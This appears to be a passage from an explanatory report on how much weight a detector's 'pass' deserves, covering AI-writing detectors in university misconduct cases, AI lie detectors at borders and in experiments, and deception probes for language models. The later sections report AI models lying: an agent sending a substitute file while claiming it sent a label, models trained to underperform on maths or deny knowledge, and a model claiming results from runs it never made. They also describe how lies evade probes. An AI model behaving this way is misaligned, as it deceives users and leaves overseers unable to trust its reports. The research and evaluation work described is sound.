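ZeroGPT may perform better than it does in the example. Cheng and colleagues tested both of the parents' detectors on 30 article introductions that ChatGPT had written from titles. The average score was 92.5 percent AI on ZeroGPT and 50 percent on Grammarly, so at most 7.5 percent of the texts can have scored 0 on ZeroGPT, while up to half could have done so on Grammarly. In a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, Grammarly gave 0 percent to eight of ten human-written articles, but ZeroGPT gave all ten at least 5 percent, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds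 some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. These samples are too small and too different to establish how strongly a score of exactly 0 on either tool indicates human writing.

### When detectors disagree

Detectors that look for the same patterns, or learn from similar examples, are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If Grammarly's detector always agreed with ZeroGPT, the second pass in the example would add no information, and the probability in the lower row would stay at 59 percent. Cheng and colleagues found that the two agreed only moderately, while ZeroGPT and a third tool, Phrasly, gave nearly identical scores. Some of that agreement comes from both tools being right, so it is not a measure of how often they are wrong together.

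Good detectors also disagree fairly often. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles. Of the 500 that Pangram labelled AI-generated, GPTZero labelled 108 human. It flagged only 10 of the 500 that Pangram labelled human. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison cannot show which tool was right, but it does show that it is not unusual for one detector to pass a text that another has flagged.

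Newby's family also chose which detectors to use and could have withheld any result that flagged the essay, though there is no sign that they did. If they had tried six independent detectors as weak as ZeroGPT and disclosed two passes, those passes would divide the odds by only about 1.2 instead of 3.4, just as five private polygraphs weaken a disclosed pass. But a university can resolve this doubt far more easily than a court can with a polygraph, because it has the essay. LaCombe could have run both detectors himself, along with others he had picked in advance.

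He would have had to count every result, because when several detectors check honest work, one of them often flags it. In Pratama's test, at least one of the three tools flagged 44 percent of the human-written abstracts, but two or more flagged only 4 percent.

### A detector of unknown accuracy

Suppose an official has never heard of the detector a student used, and thinks it is equally likely to be useless or good. A useless detector would pass 80 percent of essays as human-written, whoever wrote them. A good one would pass 95 percent of human essays and 10 percent of AI essays. On average, the official should expect the detector to pass 87.5 percent of human essays and 45 percent of AI essays, so a pass divides the odds that AI wrote the essay by about 1.9. Not knowing the error rates makes a pass weaker evidence, but it is still evidence unless the official is certain the detector is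 useless.

The official could learn more by asking which version of the detector the student used and whether it scanned the whole essay. The same questions apply to Turnitin, which Pratama did not test.

It is harder to establish how often detectors wrongly pass AI-written essays than how often they wrongly flag human-written ones. Researchers can measure false positives on essays from before ChatGPT, when almost nobody used AI to write them. But *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) notes that false negatives in real use cannot be meaningfully estimated, because nobody knows which applicants used AI. This is a good reason to be less certain about how strong the evidence from a pass is. Field studies of the polygraph have a similar problem.

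### Edited text and non-native writers

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that two of the best detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts, all unedited. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the same two detectors caught fewer than 4 percent of AI rewrites that software had reworded to sound human. A student who uses such software will usually pass, so that student's pass is almost no evidence of human writing. If Newby had used it, however, it would have had to get past two detectors yet fail completely against Turnitin.

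Light AI editing of a person's own writing causes the opposite problem. In the same experiment, Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64 percent of them after AI had lightly edited them. The flags correctly indicated AI involvement, but a university would be wrong to treat them as proof of AI authorship. ZeroGPT often misses this kind of help. In Pratama's second experiment, 58 percent of the human abstracts that AI had polished scored 0 on ZeroGPT. Newby's pass on ZeroGPT was therefore weak evidence about whether he had used Grammarly to improve his prose, but better evidence that he had not asked an AI to write the essay.

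Whether detectors are biased against non-native writers depends on the tool. Brendal Aformeziem, a doctoral student, cites an older Stanford study in which seven detectors misclassified over 61 percent of essays by non-native speakers (*Catching the wrong students*, 2026). *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on academic texts by non-native writers from before ChatGPT and found false positive rates from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent. Simple methods that rely on word predictability had the highest rates. Pratama found no false positives for GPTZero among native or non-native authors, but when AI had polished their abstracts, GPTZero labelled 25 percent of those by non-native authors as entirely AI-generated, compared with 11 percent of those by native authors.

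There is less evidence about autistic students such as Newby. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, so its results cannot show how Turnitin classifies these students' writing.

### What vendors say about low scores

A score of 0 percent means that Turnitin's software found no qualifying text that AI had likely written or altered, according to Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report*. The software examines only ordinary prose, so a low score doesn't cover lists, tables or code. For scores from 1 to 19 percent, Turnitin displays an asterisk instead of a number, because false positives are more common in that range. This protects honest students, but it also lets more AI text through without a visible score, so a pass is weaker evidence that a student didn't use AI.

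Grammarly's *AI Detector* page also warns that no detector can conclusively determine whether someone used AI. Grammarly recommends another of its products, which records how a document was written, as better proof. Neither company presents a score of 0 percent as proof of human authorship, and both warn against relying on a detector alone to accuse someone.

### Decisions at other universities

The *Casework note* from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, says that universities must prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities and that students do not have to disprove it. It also says decision-makers should understand a detector's strengths and limits, weigh its result against the other evidence, and consider whether the student's disability or first language might have affected their suspicions. Under the balance-of-probabilities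 standard, contrary detector results need only help keep the probability of misconduct from exceeding one half.

The OIA published six case summaries with the note in July 2025. In one, a panel had used a detector and compared an autistic student's essay with earlier work, but had not properly considered the student's plans and notes. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university cleared the student after reconsidering the case. In another, a student could not explain their coursework well in a viva (an oral examination) held long after they had submitted it. The OIA thought the university had relied too heavily on the viva, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025). A viva can also give the wrong result, and a student who explains the work well should get credit for it.

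A misconduct finding can stand when the other evidence is strong. In a third case, a student admitted in a viva to using AI to help write a dissertation, but had not declared it on the required form. The OIA accepted the university's mark of zero, which was based on that admission, the student's draft notes and the student's later responses (*AI and academic misconduct*, 2025). A "human-written" score would hardly have mattered against a clear admission. *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* (Ali, 2026) reports that a Dubai court confirmed a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis, pointing to its fabricated references.

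Some universities have stopped acting on detector results alone. Australian Catholic University said that in 2024 it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin was the only evidence (RNZ, 2025). The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025, and Curtin University in Australia followed in January 2026, according to Aformeziem. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed 140 universities' procedures and found that they increasingly rely on declarations, vivas and admissions.

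In one OIA case, an MBA student used a detector's result against their university, complaining that it had flagged part of the feedback on their dissertation as AI-generated. The university replied that such tools were not conclusive or reliable, and the OIA agreed that the marker's own account of the work deserved more weight. That was reasonable, since a second marker and an external examiner had also checked the assessment. A student whom Turnitin flags can offer the same kind of evidence, such as drafts or a statement from a tutor who saw the essay being written, and it should carry as much weight as the marker's account.

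## AI lie detectors used on people

Some AI programs try to detect lies from the wording of a statement or from the speaker's face, voice or eyes. The most detailed evidence on how people treat such a program's verdicts of "truthful" and "lying" comes from an online experiment in which few participants wanted the program's help.

### A lie detector for written statements

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) asked 986 people to describe something they planned to do the next weekend, and then to write a false description of a plan. Participants earned £2 if a later reader believed the lie. After removing unusable answers, the researchers had 1,536 statements, half of them false. They used these to train a classifier based on Google's language model BERT, and tested it on statements it had not been trained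 on.

The classifier was right 67 percent of the time. It flagged 81 percent of the lies, but also 47 percent of the true statements. A "truth" verdict was stronger evidence than a "lie" verdict, because it divided the odds that a statement was false by 2.8, while a "lie" verdict multiplied them by only 1.7.

Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each. They knew that half the statements were lies, that a correct judgment would earn them 50p, and that an accusation could cost the statement's author a bonus. The researchers split them into four groups of 510. One group did not have the algorithm, and another saw its verdict automatically. The other two groups could request the verdict for 5p, but the researchers blocked every request in one of them and refunded the fee. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

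| Group | Accusations | Against liars | Against truthful authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 98 (19%) | 40 | 58 |
| Could request a verdict, always blocked | 118 (23%) | 55 | 63 |
| Everyone saw the verdict | 155 (30%) | 94 | 61 |
| Could request a verdict and receive it | 162 (32%) | 83 | 79 |

Without the algorithm, people did no better than chance and were reluctant to accuse anyone. Showing everyone the verdict more than doubled the accusations against liars and hardly changed the number against truthful authors. When people could choose whether to see it, accusations rose about as much, but more of them were against truthful authors. Some of the difference between these two conditions could be due to chance.

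### Who followed the verdicts

About 32 percent of the people who could request a verdict did so. People were more likely to request one if they thought the algorithm was better at the task than they were or made few false accusations. The price was just about worth paying, since raising accuracy from 50 to 67 percent would add about 8p to the expected bonus.

People who requested and received a verdict followed 94 percent of the "truth" verdicts and 85 percent of the "lie" verdicts, a difference that was not statistically significant. People whose requests were blocked are a good comparison because they had also wanted a verdict, and they accused 28 percent of authors. A "lie" verdict raised the accusation rate to 85 percent, and a "truth" verdict lowered it to 6 percent.

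In the group that saw the verdict automatically, people went along with 87 percent of the "truth" verdicts but only 40 percent of the "lie" verdicts. Someone who ignores the algorithm and rarely accuses anyone will also agree with most "truth" verdicts, so the gap may not reflect a strong preference for them. Even without an algorithm, people left 81 percent of authors unaccused.

Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people who would not have asked for the verdict disregarded it completely, and their figures support this for both kinds of verdict. If 31 percent of the people shown a verdict without requesting it behaved like those who had requested one, the other 69 percent must have accused about 20 percent of the authors whom the algorithm flagged and 16 percent of those it passed to produce the observed rates. Both numbers are close to the 19 percent accused in the group with no algorithm.

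On this reading, the experiment shows little asymmetry in how people used the verdicts, because a minority acted on both kinds and the majority on neither. The minority may still have accused too readily. A "lie" verdict was right 63 percent of the time, so following it was the best way to earn the 50p. But someone who thinks a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed lie should accuse only when at least 67 percent sure, which is more certainty than the verdict provided.

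The participants could not have worked this out, because the researchers did not tell them how accurate the algorithm was. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) points this out and, in a later experiment, examines what happens when people do learn how accurate an AI lie detector is. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people wrongly dismissed an AI's confident accusations, which means they discounted fails rather than passes.

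Officials may behave differently. The participants judged strangers' weekend plans and lost at most 50p if they believed a liar. An immigration officer who believes a liar may be held responsible for the mistake, and may not share the participants' reluctance to accuse.

### What a pass changed at the border

From 2016 to 2019, the European Union spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that included an automated lie detector for travellers. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, used public documents to reconstruct how the detector worked. Travellers registered online and answered an animated border guard's questions, such as what was in their suitcase, while a webcam filmed them. Software measured 38 features, including blinking, reddening and head movements, and a neural network scored each answer as truthful or deceptive.

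The result went into a risk score that also drew on the traveller's documents and other data. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, says in its profile *iBorderCtrl* that travellers with a low score would get a short re-check of their information at the border, and those with a higher score a more detailed one. Machines would then compare faces, fingerprints and palm veins and recalculate the score before a guard took over. Eurasia Review's *EU Set To Test AI Guards To Protect External Borders* reports that Keeley Crockett, one of the developers, stressed that the system provided a risk score and did not make a fully automated decision.

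A favourable result was supposed to save the traveller time but would not guarantee entry. Gizmodo reported that people who passed would receive a QR code to let them through the border. But according to a project document that AlgorithmWatch obtained, travellers receive the code for completing registration, and the guard scans it to retrieve their file.

This design gave passes a definite use, whereas ICE's tool stopped doing so when it could no longer recommend release. The project ran pilots in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. *Overview of U.S. Lie Detection Systems for Airport Security Checkpoints* (Salmanowitz, 2018) reports that they were voluntary and that a fail could not stop anyone from crossing. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the official summary on the EU's research portal CORDIS, calls some of the results "very interesting and promising". It gives no error rates and no count of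 how often border guards agreed with the tool, so it does not show whether they respected a low score.

In *Parliamentary question* (2020), a written reply to the European Parliament, the European Commission promised public research reports later that year. More than five years after the project ended, AlgorithmWatch still could not get the pilot results. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents and obtained some, heavily redacted. The EU's courts held that commercial interests outweighed the public interest in releasing the rest.

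### Accuracy outside the laboratory

The published accuracy figures for iBorderCtrl come from 32 people who acted out truthful or deceptive roles, some with soap powder in their luggage as pretend drugs. The developers tested the network on nine pairs of people whose recordings it had not been trained on. It classified liars correctly 74 percent of the time on average and truth-tellers 76 percent, but its accuracy for individual liars ranged from 10 to 100 percent. With so few people and so much variation, the averages could be far from the system's true accuracy.

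Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik assumed the averages were accurate and applied them to a hypothetical 1,000 travellers, 50 of whom were lying. The system would flag about 37 liars and 232 honest people, so only 14 percent of the flagged travellers would be lying. They concluded that the system was very unlikely to work in practice.

About 98 percent of the travellers who passed would be honest, compared with 95 percent of all travellers. A fail would multiply the odds of lying by 3.0 and a pass would divide them by 2.9. If the laboratory figures held at the border, the error rates would give guards no reason to take a fail more seriously than a pass. But 13 of the 50 liars would get the shorter check, and a smuggler who learned to pass would get it every time.

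There is little sign that the figures held. Reporters who tried the system for The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) immediately got a false positive, although one test can't establish an error rate. The psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer, whose 2024 review AlgorithmWatch quotes, found no sign that anyone had checked the system on larger, independent samples before the EU paid to try it at real borders. They also argue that decades of research have found no behaviour that reliably distinguishes liars from truthful people.

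Older devices that worked well for their makers have done badly elsewhere. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tried a voice analyser for three years, at a cost of £2.4 million, and concluded that it was not useful. A similar product caught only 15 percent of deceptive people in a 2007 study. Because 85 percent of liars passed, a pass could divide the odds of lying by at most 1.2, even if the device never flagged an honest person, so an institution would be right to ignore passes from it. The US government's JASON science advisers reviewed lie detection by radar, thermal imaging, eye tracking and laser measurement of the heartbeat, and found most of these methods unproven and none mature, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2021).

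Researchers who want realistic lies have trouble finding out who lied. One team trained a detector on recordings of real trials and used the verdicts to help label testimony as truthful or deceptive. If a jury wrongly convicted an honest defendant, the team would label truthful testimony as a lie. A detector trained on many such cases could learn to flag the kind of people juries disbelieve, and its agreement with later verdicts would look like accuracy.

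### The Pentagon's research

The US Defense Department has been trying to modernise the polygraph for several years. For its Polygraph+ project, it chose two companies to build prototypes, one of which uses consumer cameras to take bodily measurements, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DIU Developing Enhanced Credibility Assessment Tool*. Four universities were to evaluate the results. The department also showed interest in software that analyses language, DefenseScoop reported.

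EyeDetect is a commercial system that calculates a credibility score from eye movements and pupil size while a person answers questions on a screen. Tests on Defense Intelligence Agency personnel in 2022 gave mixed results, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*. The Pentagon then commissioned a government laboratory to write its own scoring algorithm, and Congress added $3 million for the work.

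Biometric Update found that, as of 2025, no government directive authorised officials to use AI lie detector scores as evidence in security clearance decisions. This formally excludes both passes and fails, but a fail could still prompt further questioning, as it can with a polygraph.

The plans had narrowed by autumn 2026, at least publicly. The agency that vets people for clearances said its active polygraph research did not include generative AI, large language models, or the analysis of voices and facial expressions, but that it would keep monitoring these technologies, according to Defense News' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026). The agency did not mention another kind of AI model, described in Pentagon slides, that would search spoken and written language for "deceptive speech". The conventional polygraph remains in use, as the 2026 leak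 tests showed.

### The precedent of the early polygraph

American courts faced a similar choice about new lie detectors a century ago. James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted the jury to hear that he had passed a blood-pressure test by the psychologist William Marston. The trial judge refused, partly because the machine was not infallible. In 1923 an appeals court upheld the decision, ruling that a scientific method must first be generally accepted in its field. Appeals courts in the 1930s and 1940s usually followed this rule, even when a defendant offered the result, though they acknowledged that lie detectors could help police investigate crimes.

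Courts did not always exclude lie detector tests. In New York in 1938, a judge let Raymond Kenny, who faced at least 30 years in prison for robbing a delicatessen, present a test he had passed. The examiner had testified that his device was 100 percent accurate. Because a defendant needs only a reasonable doubt, that claim was a poor reason to admit the test, just as fallibility had been a poor reason to exclude Frye's.

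AI lie detectors could also end up being easier to use against suspects than in their favor. An agency can question someone further because they failed, without proving to anyone that its detector works, but a suspect who wants a court to consider a pass has to prove that the detector works. One advantage of software over Marston's test is that an independent expert can rerun the program on the recording, if the police keep it, and measure the program's error rates on other people. But the expert needs access to the program, and the redactions in the iBorderCtrl documents suggest that access may be hard to get.

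### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses. The ban does not extend to migration, as AlgorithmWatch complains. The Act instead lists "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk systems when police or migration, asylum and border authorities use them. These uses are legal only if other EU or national law permits them. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a European version of the Pentagon's research.

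The duties for high-risk systems on this list were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Once the Act's rules apply, developers will have to state how accurate a system is and build it to keep logs, and authorities will have to assign trained people to oversee it. These rules could help someone who has passed, because a log preserves the result and the accuracy figures show roughly what it is worth. But the Act does not oblige an authority to count a favourable result. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse any output, including a favourable one. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but the Act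 contains no warning about ignoring it when it clears someone.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an authority relies on a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously harms them. A traveller whom the system flagged could ask what part the flag played in the decision. A traveller who passed the system's test but was still turned away by guards might have no such right, because the authority could say it had not relied on the system.

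## Lie detectors for AI models

Researchers with full access to a language model can record its internal activity as it answers and ask it the same question thousands of times, which no polygraph examiner can do with a suspect. But nobody knows for certain what a model believes, so it is often unclear whether it lied. In 2026 evaluations, detectors caught most of the lies that researchers instructed models to tell, but far fewer unfamiliar kinds of lies. Passing a detector is therefore often weak evidence that a model is honest.

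### Probes and follow-up questions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. To build a probe, researchers collect activations from answers labelled honest or deceptive and train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Most probes are linear: they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results to get a score for each token. The probe typically averages these scores over the whole answer and flags the answer if the average exceeds a threshold.

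In early 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known early version, a linear probe for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Goldowsky-Dill's team told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and supplied the same factual statement as its answer both times. They ignored the last five tokens, so the probe could not learn whether the statement was true and had to pick up the model's apparent intent. The probe also worked in quite different tests, such as one in which a model concealed insider trading.

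The other main method is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as "Did you lie?" In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that the large model Qwen3-235B could tell its lies from its honest answers almost perfectly when asked, but small models did little better than chance. Models can also confess to things they have not done. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, that nobody had trained it to have. It falsely confessed in 17.5 to 20 percent of its answers, compared with 0 to 2.5 percent for two newer Qwen models.

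A model that has lied may also lie about having lied, so Cooney and colleagues combined the two methods. They ask the model whether it lied and apply a probe to its activations as it answers, whether it says yes or no. They trained this probe on models that had answered honestly, lied and confessed, or lied and denied it. In an older variant, researchers ask the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and look for a pattern in how strongly it leans towards each answer.

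### What counts as a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), an honesty test for language models, distinguishes inaccuracy, where a model's belief is false, from lying, where its answer contradicts its belief. Cooney and colleagues similarly define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone.

Researchers usually test what a model believes by asking a question in a neutral setting, then asking it again under pressure to see whether the answer changes. This test is not conclusive. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it or may have learned the sentence by rote, and in either case there would be no lie to detect.

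A model may also have no access to the reason for its answer. Hopkins and colleagues showed models multiple-choice questions in which a star marked the correct option, then gave them one with the star on a wrong option. Models that chose the starred option often justified it with arguments about the subject, without mentioning the star. They may have hidden the real reason or had no access to it.

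Labels based on such tests contain many mistakes. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model review their labels, about 25 percent changed. Cooney and colleagues ran an automated check on part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from several models. The check's results differed from 34 percent of the "lie" labels and 13 percent of the "honest" ones.

These mistakes can make passes look less informative than they are. If a third of the supposed lies in a test are really honest errors, a perfect detector will seem to miss a third of the lies. A pass will appear to reduce the odds of lying only by a factor of 3, when it actually rules lying out.

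Researchers can check a model's claims against a record of what it did, without having to determine what it believes. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks involving email, shopping and payments. One agent had to forward a return label but could not read the attachment. It created a text file with the same name, sent that instead, and told the user it had sent the printable label. Researchers can detect this kind of deception from a log, but they cannot use one to tell whether a model is lying about its goals.

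### Flags and passes at a 1 percent false positive rate

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their 2025 probe caught 96 percent of deceptive answers in a role-playing test, with a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of ordinary honest answers. Cooney and colleagues later found that the published code calculated the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole answers. With a corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

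The correction weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a flag. By the usual likelihood-ratio formula, at 96 percent detection a flag would multiply the odds of deception by 96, and a pass would divide them by about 25. At 73.2 percent, a flag still multiplies the odds by 73, but a pass divides them by only 3.7. This is because the share of deceptive answers missed rose almost sevenfold, from 4 to 26.8 percent, while the share caught fell by only about a quarter.

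Even a strong flag is usually wrong when lies are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a model's million answers are lies. At these error rates, the probe flags 732 lies and 9,990 honest answers, so only about 7 percent of its flags are correct. Among the answers it doesn't flag, about 1 in 3,700 is a lie, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall. A developer who dismisses a single flag as a false alarm will probably be right, but dismissing them all means ignoring a group of answers that are 68 times as likely as average to be lies.

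It also matters whether the 1 percent refers to single answers or to whole tasks. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an agent's runs averaged 16 turns. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 1 percent of turns and catches 20 percent of deceptive runs. If its false flags occurred independently, about 15 percent of honest 16-turn runs would contain at least one, so a flag somewhere in a run would multiply the odds of deception by only about 1.3. False flags probably cluster in certain runs, which would make a flag more informative.

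### Instructed lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 models, which had from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used about 5,000 answers to trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. In half of the cases, the instructions encouraged the model to lie, for example by pressuring it or giving it a role to play. The detectors generally worked better on more capable models.

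The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something. Some treated the user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Others deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. The researchers kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth.

The study reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed. For the follow-up probe, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 on instructed lies to 0.65 on trained ones. For a probe of the 2025 type, it fell from 0.85 to 0.52. For the detector based on unrelated questions, it fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The table below shows what these medians would mean if each detector had wrongly flagged exactly 1 percent of honest answers.

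| Detector | Kind of lie | Lies missed | A flag multiplies the odds by | A pass divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-type probe | Instructed | 29% | 71 | 3.4 |
| 2025-type probe | Trained | 95% | 5 | 1.04 |
| Follow-up probe | Instructed | 37% | 63 | 2.7 |
| Follow-up probe | Trained | 69% | 31 | 1.4 |
| Unrelated questions | Instructed | 29% | 71 | 3.4 |
| Unrelated questions | Trained | 99% | 1 | 1 |

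The 1 percent false positive rate is an assumption, because the researchers set the thresholds on ordinary chat answers, and questions about hidden behaviour may trigger more false flags. If the follow-up probe wrongly flagged 10 percent of honest answers to those questions, the same balanced accuracy would mean it caught 40 percent of the trained lies. A flag would then multiply the odds of a lie by 4 instead of 31, and a pass would divide them by 1.5 instead of 1.4. An institution that acts on flags therefore needs to know the false positive rate for the kind of question it asks.

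A fourth detector, another AI model that read the written reasoning, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The researchers had selected those lies because the reasoning revealed them, so the test favoured this detector.

### How the kind of lie changes the miss rate

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), a follow-up to Liars' Bench, shows how much misses can vary. The researchers trained probes on direct lies from another dataset and tested them on four kinds of lie. The table gives the results for a standard linear probe on one layer of the model Mistral Small. The ranking score is the probability that the probe rates a random lie as more deceptive than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance.

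| What the model did | Lies missed | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself | 1% | 0.84 |
| Denied knowing the user's gender | 90% | 0.56 |
| Gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question on a dangerous subject | 24% | 0.31 |
| Denied knowing how to do something dangerous | Almost 100% | 0.13 |

Moustafa and colleagues leave testing at strict false positive rates to future work, so these figures do not give full likelihood ratios, but they do limit how much evidence of honesty a pass can provide. If a probe misses 90 percent of lies, a pass can divide the odds of lying by at most about 1.1, even if the probe never flags an honest answer. In the last row, a pass provides essentially no evidence of honesty. The low ranking score in that row means the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

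The model's activations did contain the missing information. A probe that the researchers trained on examples of the same lies about dangerous knowledge had a ranking score of 0.95. But it is difficult to know in advance which kind of lie to train a probe for.

Natarajan and colleagues tried to match probes to kinds of deception. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets using the model Gemma 2 9B. The average ranking score was 0.69 for a generic probe, 0.72 for the best single probe, and 0.80 when they picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. The last figure is an upper limit, because a developer testing a new model does not know which probe will be best. But in tests on artificial data, choosing a probe in advance often helped when the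 researchers knew the kind of deception.

Natarajan and colleagues note that probes often produce false positives on fiction and harmless acting. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a false statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when a user has asked it to play a flat-earther, because people may still be misled. Whether a flag on role-play is a false positive can therefore depend on the definition of a lie.

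Their stress test used 8,916 answers from three models playing 15 characters, including a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. At first, the false answers came with instructions to play a character and the true ones with instructions to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. The researchers then put both kinds of answer after the same role-play instructions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the follow-up probe's ranking score fell from 0.90 to 0.33. A score of 0.33 means the probe usually rated true answers as more deceptive than false ones.

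One reason is that many probes had learned to detect disobedience. In another test, the researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the correct answers as more deceptive. Von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe using examples in which the truthful answer disobeys an instruction, and its ranking score in the role-play test was 0.98. They warn that it may have weaknesses they did not test for.

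Detectors that ask questions also struggle with new kinds of lie. Hopkins and colleagues trained models to answer "Did you lie?" correctly, which raised the ranking score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but only to 0.70–0.75 on others. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector almost perfectly distinguished truthful answers from lies that a model had been told to tell, but could barely recognise lies that the model told unprompted.

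*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions, then pressed them to change their answers. In most of the larger models, a probe detected the resulting lies almost perfectly. This is good evidence that probes can detect when a model contradicts an answer it has just given, but it does not show that they can detect a hidden goal.

At the follow-up probe's assumed rates for trained lies, ten independent passes would divide the odds that the model is lying by about 37. But as with repeated polygraphs, a probe that misses a certain kind of lie once will probably miss it all ten times. Training a model against a detector can also make a pass weaker evidence of honesty, because the model may learn to tell lies that the detector misses.

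### Two possible patterns of adoption

These detectors are still mainly research tools, so how institutions will use them is conjecture. Two patterns of use seem plausible, and they would lead to opposite mistakes.

In the first conjectured pattern, an institution holds a detector's flags against a model but doesn't believe the model's truthful reports when they pass. For example, a regulator might restrict one model because a probe flagged its denial of a hidden goal. When another model's denial passes, the regulator dismisses the result because a deceptive model would say the same thing and might fool the probe. The public would blame the regulator for approving a dangerous model but might never learn that it had held back a safe one.

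The regulator would be right to give the pass little weight if nobody had tested the probe on hidden goals, but that would not justify discounting a pass on every report a model makes. If an agent says it could not finish a task, and the probe has proved reliable on similar reports, a pass is a good reason to believe the agent.

In the second conjectured pattern, a developer who is eager to release a model treats passes as clearance and explains flags away. A flag could cause an expensive delay, while the harm from a missed lie may come later and fall on someone else. The CIA made a similar mistake when it trusted the polygraphs Aldrich Ames had passed, despite his unexplained spending. Each excuse for a flag may sound reasonable, because most flags are false when lies are rare, and probes do react to fiction. But the developer would also have to ask whether the probe could have missed the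 lies that matter most.

The developer can also choose which detector's result to report. If three independent probes each catch 73.2 percent of lies, at least one of them will pass a given lie 61 percent of the time. If the developer reported only the most favorable result, a pass would divide the odds of lying by only about 1.6, instead of 3.7 for a probe chosen in advance.

The regulator and the developer could disagree about the same results, because the regulator is harmed most by a missed lie while the developer is harmed most by a flag. Which pattern becomes more common may therefore depend on who runs the detector and who decides how to act on the result.

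### What developers report in 2026

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and the safety tests they ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates a model's activations into written explanations. An AI investigator used the tool to look for differences between what the model wrote and what its activations suggested.

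In one case, an early version of the model redesigned the computer opponent in a browser game and wrote that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it could not run the code. The tool interpreted the activations as the model "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". In other cases, the model seemed to represent an action as wrong but described it to the user as routine. Anthropic judged that none of these patterns indicated significant misalignment and said they were consistent with earlier models.

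That judgment somewhat resembles the second pattern, but it may be correct. Lying about a test run is different from secretly working against the user, and Anthropic published the unfavourable examples. However, finding the same behaviour in earlier models does not make it harmless. The investigator examined only conversations that other monitoring had already flagged, so the results cannot show how often the tool would miss a lie in a conversation that looked normal. Anthropic gives no error rates for the tool.

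The tool also suggested that the model sometimes treats its answers about itself as a scripted performance. If the tool is reliable, this is a reason to trust those answers less, including the reassuring ones, but it is hard to say how much less without error rates.

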